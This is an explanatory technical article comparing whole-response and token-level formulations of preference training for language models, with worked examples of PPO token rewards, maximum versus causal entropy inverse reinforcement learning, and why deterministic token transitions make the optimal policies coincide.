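# Whole-response and token-level preference learning in language models, and the role of deterministic token transitions

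## What are the two ways to describe a language model answering a prompt?

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of existing text, then adjust it so that its answers suit the people who read them. In much of this adjustment, people compare answers, and a training algorithm raises the probability of answers like the ones they preferred. Researchers describe how a model answers a prompt in two ways. In the whole-response view, the complete answer is a single choice that gets one score. In the token-level view, the answer is a long series of choices, each adding one token.

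Both descriptions fit the same program and the same text. It is less obvious that they lead to the same best model after training. This matters in practice because a standard training method uses parts of both.

### Tokens, prefixes and policies

A token is the unit of text that a model produces at each step, usually a word or a fragment of one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a version of OpenAI's early model GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A language model draws one token from its vocabulary, appends it to the text, and repeats this with the longer text until it draws a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. The prefix is the prompt plus all the tokens produced so far.

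A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Here the policy, written $\pi$, is the language model itself. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, with $y_{<t}$ standing for the tokens before position $t$, the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

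*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) illustrates the process with the prompt "The color of the sky", to which a model adds "is" and then "blue". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "is" a probability of 0.8, then "blue" 0.5, then the end-of-sequence token 0.9. The response "is blue" then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36.

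### One choice or many

The whole-response view treats answering a prompt as a contextual bandit, a decision problem with a single step. The learner sees a context, picks one action, and receives a reward, a number it tries to maximize. The prompt is the context and the complete response "is blue" is the action, which the model picks with probability 0.36.

In the token-level view, the same response is a path through a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has states, actions, a reward for taking an action in a state, and transition probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. The state at step $t$ is the prefix, $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$, and the action is the next token, $a_t = y_t$. The response "is blue" now takes three actions, because ending the text is also an action.

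| | Whole-response view | Token-level view |
|---|---|---|
| State or context | the prompt | the prefix |
| Action | a complete response | one token |
| Decisions in "is blue" | 1 | 3 |
| After the action | the problem ends | the prefix grows by one token |
| Natural place for a reward | the response | each token |

The two views make the problem look very different in size. In one task, Ziegler and colleagues had the model continue a passage by 24 tokens. This is one decision among 50,257²⁴ (about 10¹¹³) options in the whole-response view, but 24 decisions among 50,257 options each in the token-level view.

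Papers use different terms for these views. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "completion-level", and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contrasts a "trajectory-wise" perspective with a "token-wise" one. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions, which for text means the prompt and the response.

The token-level view can represent a score for the whole response. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give every token a reward of zero except the end-of-sequence token, which receives the full score $R(x, y)$. The rewards then add up to $R(x, y)$, so the expected total is the same in both views. They assume that generation ends with probability 1, which a maximum length guarantees in practice.

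The sum also has to count late rewards at full weight. Many MDPs multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, which would make a long answer lose part of its score merely for being long. Training on text normally sets the factor to 1. Sun and van der Schaar point out that a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is then worth as much as one of 300.

### The transition rule

The next state is always the prefix with the chosen token appended:

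$$P\big(s_{t+1} = (x, y_{<t}, y_t) \mid s_t = (x, y_{<t}),\ a_t = y_t\big) = 1.$$

After the prefix "The color of the sky is", the model's next token is random and might be "blue", "grey" or "changing". But once the token is "blue", the next prefix can only be "The color of the sky is blue". Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, identify this as a key difference from the usual settings of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. In a language model, all the randomness is in the policy, which chooses the token, and none is in the transitions from one prefix to the next.

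By contrast, a robot's wheels can slip when its controller sends the command "turn left", so the same command in the same position can lead to several next positions. Even when an environment follows fixed rules, the learner may not know them. Sun and van der Schaar class the transitions of Atari games and simulated locomotion as unknown, while those of text are known in advance because each step only appends a token.

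The rule has a direct effect on probabilities. In a general MDP, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes it out, the probability of a trajectory multiplies three kinds of factor:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0) \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states. For text, every factor $P$ equals 1. What remains is the probability of the prompt times $\pi(y \mid x)$, so the environment contributes nothing to the odds of one response over another. Each prefix also contains its own history, which means that only one sequence of tokens leads to it from a given prompt.

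In the whole-response view, there are no state transitions, because one completion does not determine the next prompt. Lambert lists this absence as one of the differences between training on human feedback and standard reinforcement learning. The token-level view does have transitions, but they are deterministic as long as only the model adds text during the response.

### Learning from human comparisons

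Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, begins with people judging responses. Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four responses to the same input and asked them to pick the best one, because people in early experiments found it hard to give consistent absolute scores. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected judgments on pairs of summaries. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time. In all three projects, people judged whole responses, not individual tokens.

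People disagree about such comparisons. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A model of their choices therefore has to yield probabilities, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a reward $r(x, y)$ and that the probability of preferring $y^1$ to $y^2$ depends only on the first response's lead in reward, $\Delta = r(x, y^1) - r(x, y^2)$:

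$$P(y^1 \succ y^2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{1 + e^{\Delta}} = \sigma(\Delta),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Only the difference counts: adding the same number to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes no prediction.

Developers do not know $r$, so they train a second network, the reward model, to estimate it. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x, y^w) - r(x, y^l))$ over pairs in which labelers preferred $y^w$ to $y^l$.

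Bradley–Terry also has a token-level form. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, replace the single reward of a response with the sum of its token rewards:

$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s^1_t, a^1_t) - \sum_t r(s^2_t, a^2_t)\Big).$$

If every token before the last has zero reward, this formula becomes the whole-response formula. But the predicted preference between two responses depends only on the total reward of each, so a reward of 1 on "blue" gives the same predicted preference for "is blue" over some other answer as a reward of 1 on the end-of-sequence token.

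With a reward model in hand, the last stage of training adjusts the policy to earn high rewards without moving far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the objective as

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

with the KL term also averaged over prompts. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a copy of the model from just before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution over responses departs from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses that the trained model produces, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. The number $\beta$ sets the price of departing.

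Stiennon and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues add that in their writing-style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because labelers judged only style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

Preference training is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) discusses it alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. Checking the final answer also scores the response as a whole, so the choice between whole-response and token-level descriptions arises there too.

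### Where the two views meet

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm in all three OpenAI projects above, samples responses from the current model, estimates for each token whether it led to more reward than expected, and raises or lowers that token's probability in small, limited steps. It therefore needs a reward for each token, while the reward model supplies one number for the whole response. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, write down how common open-source implementations bridge the gap:

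$$r_{\text{PPO}}(s_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} -\beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} & \text{if } t < T, \\[2ex] r(x,y) - \beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} & \text{if } t = T. \end{cases}$$

The last token receives the learned reward, and every token receives a KL term. In this example, the reference model gives "is blue" the earlier probabilities, and training has raised the probability of "is" to 0.9 and of "blue" to 0.8. The reward model scores the response at 1, and $\beta$ is 0.05, the value in most of the PPO runs in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024).

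| Token | Trained model | Reference model | Log ratio | Reward in PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1178 | −0.0059 |
| blue | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4700 | −0.0235 |
| end of sequence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0000 |
| Whole response | 0.648 | 0.36 | 0.5878 | 0.9706 |

The bottom row is the same whether one adds up the token rewards or scores the whole response at once, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A single log ratio can be negative, which turns the penalty into a small bonus, but its average over the trained model's own tokens is the KL divergence at that prefix, which is never negative. Brown and colleagues use this average to show that, without discounting, the KL divergence between whole responses equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. They conclude that the two views of the training problem are equivalent.

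Some papers write the PPO formula differently. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues put only $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ into the token reward and add the trained policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, as a separate bonus, which gives the same expected total.

Early papers already mixed the two views. Stiennon and colleagues note that their reward model scores only entire summaries, although each time step in their PPO training is one token. The InstructGPT paper calls its training environment "a bandit environment" and in the same paragraph adds a KL penalty at each token. Neither paper treats this as a problem, but Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues call it a contradiction because the reward comes from a bandit model while the optimisation runs token by token. The mismatch also mattered to them because the original derivation of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits a policy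 to comparisons without a separate reward model, uses only the whole-response view. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the mismatch is one reason why PPO performs below its potential on language models.

"Contradiction" is probably too strong a word for the objective, since the totals are exactly equal. What happens within a response is harder to reconcile, because PPO has to estimate the value of unfinished responses that no labeler scored, and the comparisons don't determine how the reward is divided among the tokens. Equal totals alone don't show that a method using token rewards will find the best policy for whole responses.

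A closely related problem arose earlier in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Its maximum entropy methods treat behaviour with higher reward as exponentially more probable, much as the Bradley–Terry model does with responses. One version of these methods assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, and another assigns them to single actions. The two versions can disagree when the outcomes of actions are random.

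## Why does maximum entropy over trajectories become optimistic when outcomes are random?

In inverse reinforcement learning, many reward functions explain the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) faced this ambiguity in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they used GPS records of 25 taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh, to infer how the drivers traded off time, turns and types of road.

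They described each route by features, such as miles of interstate or the number of hard left turns, and assumed that its reward $R(\tau)$ is a weighted sum of them. The model then had to match the drivers' average feature counts. Many distributions over routes do that. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau)$, which is the most spread-out distribution that still fits. It has the form

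$$p(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R(\tau)}$ over all routes. Two routes with equal rewards are equally probable, and one more unit of reward makes a route $e \approx 2.72$ times as probable.

A competing model assigned probabilities to the turns at each junction, with a turn's probability increasing exponentially with the quality of the best route after it. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The competing model gives the third route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while the trajectory model gives each route one third. On held-out trips, the trajectory model's most probable route matched at least 90% of the real route in 53.0% of cases, compared with 50.4% for the competing model.

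Roads were an easy setting in one respect: a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left.

### The 2008 formula for random outcomes

For environments with chance, Ziebart and colleagues first imagined drawing every chance outcome in advance. Each draw leaves a problem without chance, to which the formula above applies, and the full model averages over the draws. That average is generally intractable. They therefore assumed that randomness in the transitions has "a limited effect on behavior" and that $Z$ is the same for every draw, which gives

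$$p(\tau) \propto \Big[\rho_0(s_0)\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]\, e^{R(\tau)/\beta}.$$

In this trajectory maximum entropy model, a trajectory's probability is proportional to its probability under the environment times the exponential of its reward. Their paper uses $\beta = 1$, and a smaller $\beta$ puts more probability on high rewards. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches the idea, and adds the environment's dynamics to the trajectory distribution when transitions are random.

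An agent chooses once between two actions, with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform prior over them. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The gamble gives a reward of 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 0.5.

| Trajectory | Chance of the outcome | Exponential of the reward | Weight | Probability in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 0.15 |
| Gamble and win | 0.1 | 148.41 | 14.84 | 0.80 |
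| Gamble and lose | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The gamble's total weight is 15.74, so its probability is 15.74/18.46 = 0.85. In the model, a gamble wins with probability 14.84/15.74, or 94%, although the true probability is 10%.

No policy could produce trajectories in these proportions. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) points out that a trajectory containing a transition of probability $\epsilon$ can never have a probability above $\epsilon$, whatever the agent does. An agent that always gambled would win 10% of the time, but 80% of the model's trajectories are winning gambles. An agent that copied only the model's action probabilities would gamble 85% of the time and, at the real odds, earn 0.57 on average, less than the 0.75 it would earn by choosing between the two actions with equal probability.

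The example breaks the assumption behind the formula, because $Z$ is 151.1 if the draw is a win and 3.7 if it is a loss. Averaging over the draws without the assumption gives the gamble a probability of only 0.34. That version is also flawed, because it fits a separate choice to each draw, as if the gambler had seen the result beforehand, so 29% of its gamblers win.

### Paying for luck

Moving the chance factor into the exponent makes the source of the optimism easier to see. At $\beta = 1$, $P \cdot e^{R} = e^{R + \log P}$, so the log-probability acts as a penalty on reward, as if the agent could choose a lucky outcome by accepting the penalty. The penalty for winning is $-\log 0.1 = 2.30$, which reduces the reward from 5 to 2.70, still more than the safe reward of 1. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, similarly describe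 the older approach as an agent "paying" a log-probability penalty to ignore the real randomness, and call this interpretation disconcerting.

The penalty grows slowly as the odds get worse. At one-in-a-million odds it is only 13.8, so a prize of 20 would still beat the safe payment, although the prize's average value is 0.00002.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reaches the same formula in a way that explains why luck is for sale. Levine attaches to each step a yes-or-no variable for whether the step was "optimal", with probability $e^{r}$ of a yes, and asks which trajectories are probable given a yes at every step. (The rewards must not exceed zero for $e^r$ to be a probability. Subtracting 5 from every payoff in the example achieves this and changes none of the results.)

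Learning that a gambler did well is strong evidence that the gambler won, and Bayes's rule raises the probability of a win from 10% to 94%. Someone deciding whether to gamble doesn't have that evidence, so the probability of a win is still 10%. The calculation is correct as an inference about a past success, but the resulting action probabilities are wrong as advice about whether to gamble.

### Causal entropy

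The 2010 correction by Ziebart and colleagues keeps the environment's probabilities fixed and maximises only the entropy of the actions, each given what the agent knows when taking it. This quantity is the causal entropy. When the current state contains all the relevant history, it is

$$H(A \,\|\, S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] = \sum_t H(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The double bar distinguishes causal entropy from the ordinary conditional entropy $H(A \mid S)$, which conditions each action on the entire sequence of states, including later ones. Under the ordinary definition, a gambler's bet can depend on a result that hasn't happened yet, which the causal definition rules out.

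The maximum causal entropy objective is close to the one used in preference training. With $n$ actions available, the entropy at a state equals $\log n$ minus the KL divergence from a uniform choice. Maximising expected reward plus $\beta$ times the causal entropy is therefore the same as maximising expected reward with a KL penalty, except that the penalty is measured from a uniform policy instead of the reference model.

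In the example, the causal model uses the gamble's average payoff. The gamble's weight is therefore $e^{0.5} = 1.65$, against 2.72 for the safe action, so its probability is 0.38. The model still gambles more than a pure reward maximiser, which would never gamble, because entropy favours some spread over the actions, but its gambles win 10% of the time.

Gleave and Toyer show how the two kinds of entropy are related. Without discounting, and from a fixed starting state, the entropy of whole trajectories splits into two parts:

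$$H(S, A) = \underbrace{\sum_t H(a_t \mid s_t)}_{\text{causal entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_t H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}_{\text{entropy of the transitions}}.$$

The second part is zero when every action has only one possible result. The 2008 and 2010 models are then identical, as Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019) note in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When actions can have more than one result, maximising the whole sum gives a bonus to actions with uncertain results, which Gleave and Toyer warn may be risky.

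The bonus depends on how random an action's outcome is, whether or not the randomness is useful. Suppose a third action leads to one of two equally likely states, each worth 1. At $\beta = 1$ and with the real odds kept, its bonus of $\log 2$ would make it twice as probable as the safe action, which has the same payoff. The original gamble has a transition entropy of 0.33, which would raise its probability from 0.38 to 0.46.

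That is well below 0.85, because the 2008 formula has a different fault and goes wrong only when the possible results differ in value. It gives the third action no bonus, because the probabilities of the two states add up to 1, which makes the action's weight equal to that of the safe one.

In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) call the 2008 derivation for random transitions heuristic. They prove that the formula exactly solves a different problem, which is to find, among all distributions over trajectories that match the observed features, the one closest in KL divergence to the environment's own dynamics.

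This gives the formula a rigorous basis but doesn't remove the optimism. The KL divergence of Snoswell and colleagues penalises departures from the true transition probabilities, but a large enough reward outweighs the penalty. When transitions are random, the best distribution over paths may therefore not be the product of any policy and the true transition probabilities. If only such products are allowed, the transition terms in the divergence cancel, leaving the negative of the causal entropy. The causal model is therefore the same optimisation with the transition probabilities fixed at their true values.

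### Two ways to value an uncertain future

In problems with many steps, both models work backward from the end and compute the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action from the values $V(s')$ of the states that may follow. Reinforcement learning researchers call this step a backup. The two models use different ones:

$$Q_{\text{traj}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{V(s')/\beta}\big], \qquad Q_{\text{causal}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big].$$

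The remaining steps are the same in both. The value of a state is $V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$, a smoothed maximum over actions, and the policy is $\pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}$. The smoothed maximum is appropriate for actions because the agent chooses them, but the trajectory model applies the same kind of operation to random outcomes, which the agent does not choose.

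Jensen's inequality shows which backup is larger. The exponential function is convex, so the average of exponentials is never below the exponential of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{V/\beta}\big] \ \ge\ e^{\mathbb{E}[V]/\beta} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{V/\beta}\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[V].$$

The two sides are equal only if every possible next state has the same value. The trajectory backup can therefore overestimate the value of an uncertain action but never underestimate it. Any excess carries over to earlier states, because each backup uses the values already computed for later ones.

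In the example, the trajectory backup values the gamble at $\log 15.74 = 2.76$ instead of its average, 0.5. The size of the error depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 10$, the backup values the gamble at 0.63, close to the average. At $\beta = 0.1$, it values the gamble at 4.77, nearly the full prize. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the backup treats the best possible outcome as certain.

Levine warns that a single very good outcome can dominate the trajectory backup even when disastrous outcomes are likely. In Gleave and Toyer's RiskyPath example, an agent can take a two-step path that always reaches a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that leads half the time to the goal and half the time to a state worth −100. The trajectory formula subtracts only $\log 2$ from the value of the good outcome to account for its probability of one half. With a small enough discount factor, it favours the shortcut, although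 the two-step path always has the higher expected return.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the bias to an implicit assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics. Its remedy, like Levine's, is to search only among distributions that use the true transition probabilities, which again yields the causal backup.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulated chases on a four-by-four grid. Each of three agents had a fixed probability, between 0.2 and 1, of succeeding at an attempted move. The models learned from five 40-step trajectories and then predicted the agents' actions in another one. Across six such settings, the causal model consistently predicted better than the older approach. The test was small and artificial, but its moves could fail at random, a kind of chance that the taxi data lacked. The 2010 paper also proves that,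 among predictors that use only past information, the causal model has the smallest worst-case log loss over all behaviour that matches the observed features.

### Inferring rewards from people who cannot choose their luck

Inverse reinforcement learning infers reward from behaviour, so the optimism about luck makes it underestimate how much people care. Suppose many people choose between the safe payment and the gamble, their reward is the money, and they behave as the causal model predicts. Then 38% gamble, 10% of the gamblers win, and average earnings are 0.81. An analyst assumes that the reward is $\theta$ times the money and estimates $\theta$, whose true value is 1.

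The analyst recovers $\theta = 1$ with the causal model but gets an estimate of about 0.05 with the trajectory formula. At $\theta = 1$, the formula predicts average earnings of 4.17 because it treats people who want money as more likely to win. The observed average is 0.81, barely above the 0.75 that random choice would earn, so the formula fits the data best when it assumes that people hardly care about money.

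The algorithm in the 2008 paper computes action probabilities with the optimistic backup, then predicts the actions' results with the real odds. Snoswell and colleagues show that this procedure only approximates the averages that the model requires, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. In the gambling example, the procedure can't fit the data because its gambling share stays above 48% for every value of $\theta$. The exact algorithm that Snoswell and colleagues propose learned rewards better in their experiments, but it fits the same trajectory formula, so the optimistic bias remains.

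A more flexible reward doesn't help. Suppose the analyst fixes the safe payment's reward at 1 and fits separate rewards for winning and losing. The gamblers in the data win at exactly the rate expected by chance, and the trajectory formula can reproduce this only if the two rewards are equal. Fitting both at 0.5 matches the data perfectly, but it implies that nobody prefers winning to losing.

The fitted model predicts wrongly when the odds change. If the chance of winning rises to 90%, the people actually gamble 97% of the time, but the model still predicts 38%. The causal model could not have found the value of the prize from the first data set either, because behaviour at a single set of odds reveals only the gamble's average reward. Observing the same people at different odds would determine the two rewards that make up that average.

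## Why does the optimism vanish when a step only appends a token?

The trajectory and causal backups differ only when an action's possible results differ in value. Appending a token has only one possible result, so the two models are the same for text. We still have to show that multiplying this model's token probabilities gives the best policy for whole responses.

### The best policy for whole responses

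Preference training maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a single choice, the maximum has a closed form, which Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, calls classical. Let each option $z$ have a score $f(z)$ and a reference probability $\mu(z)$, and define

$$\pi^*(z) = \mu(z)\, e^{(f(z)-c)/\beta}, \qquad c = \beta \log \sum_z \mu(z)\, e^{f(z)/\beta}.$$

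The constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the definition for the score gives $f(z) = c + \beta \log(\pi^*(z)/\mu(z))$. Any policy $\pi$ then achieves

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) = c + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log\frac{\pi^*}{\mu} - \log\frac{\pi}{\mu}\Big] = c - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The last divergence is positive unless $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy, and $c$ is the result it achieves.

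In the whole-response view, the options are the complete responses to a prompt and the score is the reward, which gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This has the same shape as the trajectory maximum entropy formula, with the reference model in the place of the environment's probabilities.

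### The same policy, one token at a time

In the token-level view, the policy makes a choice at every prefix, and the closed form applies to each of these choices. The score of a token is now $Q^*(s,a)$, its immediate reward plus the value of continuing optimally. This gives the causal model's backup again, now weighted by the reference model's probabilities, in three equations known as the soft Bellman equations:

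$$\begin{aligned}
Q^*(s,a) &= r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^*(s')\big],\\
V^*(s) &= \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta},\\
\pi^*(a \mid s) &= \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta}.
\end{aligned}$$

The value $V^*$ is zero once the response has ended. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang et al., 2017) gives the version with an entropy bonus instead of a reference model, for problems such as controlling simulated robots. Its equations average over next states because an action in those problems may have several results.

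For text, the next state $s_{t+1}$ is the prefix with the token appended, so the average has only one term:

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

*VIMPO* (2026) starts from the same simplification to compute values from a model's token probabilities, without training a separate value network. Putting it into the equation for the policy and taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) = V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t) + r(s_t,a_t).$$

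Now add up this equation over all the tokens of a response. The value of each intermediate prefix appears once with a plus sign, when the response reaches the prefix, and once with a minus sign, when the next token extends it. These terms cancel. The value after the last token is zero, so only the value of the prompt remains:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - V^*(x) = r(x,y) - V^*(x).$$

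The left side follows because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities. Solving for $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - V^*(x))/\beta}$. The probabilities of all responses add to 1, so $e^{V^*(x)/\beta}$ must equal $Z(x)$. The token-level solution is therefore identical to the whole-response solution.

If next states were random, the terms would not cancel. Each step would leave a difference of $\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] - V^*(s_{t+1})$, the expected value of the next state minus the value of the actual one. This difference is negative when the next state is better than expected. For the winning gamble in the earlier example, it is 0.5 − 5 = −4.5, which reduces the exponential factor from $e^{5}$ to $e^{0.5}$. The causal model includes this correction for luck, but the trajectory formula omits it. For text, the correction is always zero because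 the current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state.

Gleave and Toyer prove the corresponding result for inverse reinforcement learning, as Lemma 3.4 of their primer. If the transitions and the starting state are both deterministic, the causal model gives every feasible trajectory the probability

$$p(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big), \qquad Z = e^{V(s_0)},$$

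and every other trajectory a probability of zero. A trajectory is feasible if each state follows from the one before, which for text means that each prefix extends the previous one by the chosen token. Determinism enters their proof twice: it removes the transition probabilities from the product, and it removes the average over next states. Their model has no reference model and sets $\beta = 1$, but adding $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$ to each token's reward turns their formula into the one for preference training.

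### An example with four responses

Take a language with two tokens, A and B, in which every response has exactly two tokens. The reference model gives each token a probability of one half at every step, and $\beta = 1$. In the whole-response view, the optimal policy comes from a single table:

| Response | Reward | Exponential of the reward | Times reference probability | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
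| AA | 2.197 | 9 | 2.25 | 0.500 |
| AB | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.056 |
| BA | 1.386 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| BB | 1.386 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| Total | | | $Z$ = 4.50 | 1 |

The token-level calculation works backward from the last token. After a first A, the exponentiated reward is 9 if the second token is A and 1 if it is B, so $V^*(\text{A}) = \log(\tfrac12 \cdot 9 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1) = \log 5$, and the optimal policy gives a second A probability $\tfrac12 \cdot 9/5 = 0.9$. After a first B, the exponentiated reward is 4 for either token, so $V^*(\text{B}) = \log 4$, and each token keeps its probability of one half.

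At the prompt, $V^*(x) = \log(\tfrac12 \cdot 5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 4) = \log 4.5$, which is $\log Z$. The policy chooses A first with probability $\tfrac12 \cdot 5/4.5 = 0.556$ and B first with probability 0.444. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives 0.556 × 0.9 = 0.500 for AA, 0.556 × 0.1 = 0.056 for AB, and 0.444 × 0.5 = 0.222 for each of BA and BB, as in the table.

In the log ratio for AA, the first token contributes $\log 5 - \log 4.5 = 0.105$ and the second contributes $\log 9 - \log 5 = 0.588$. The $\log 5$ terms cancel, so the total is $\log 9 - \log 4.5 = \log 2$. This matches the doubling of AA's probability from 0.25 to 0.5.

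The optimal policy scores 1.50 on the training objective, and the reference model scores 1.24. A policy that always writes AA scores only 0.81, because the objective subtracts a KL penalty of 1.39 from its reward of 2.20.

The cancellation also requires that later rewards not be discounted. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, a prefix's value is added as $\gamma V^*$ when the response reaches that prefix but subtracted as $V^*$ when the next token extends it, so part of each value remains. A discount factor of 0.9 would lower the probability of AA from 0.500 to 0.495. The difference is small because the response has only two tokens. Gleave and Toyer's lemma allows discounting, but it then raises each action's probability to the power $\gamma^t$, and the results no longer add up to 1.

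### Optimism about choices that the model controls

The values can also be written without a recursion. Without the average over next states, the soft Bellman equations give

$$e^{V^*(s)/\beta} = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(s,a)/\beta}\, e^{V^*(s')/\beta}\big],$$

and replacing $V^*(s')$ in the same way, again and again until the response ends, leads to

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{\text{later } t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big) \,\Big|\, s\Big].$$

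To compute the optimal value of a prefix $s$, we sample many completions of $s$ from the reference model, average the exponential of their rewards, and take the logarithm. This is Theorem 2.2 of *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which credits it to earlier work. The formula for $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same, with the next token fixed as $a$.

The optimism seems at first to have come back, because the formula averages exponentials. A few excellent outcomes can dominate that average, as one lucky win dominated the value of the gamble. After a first A, for example, the reference model earns an average reward of 1.10, but $V^*(\text{A})$ is 1.61.

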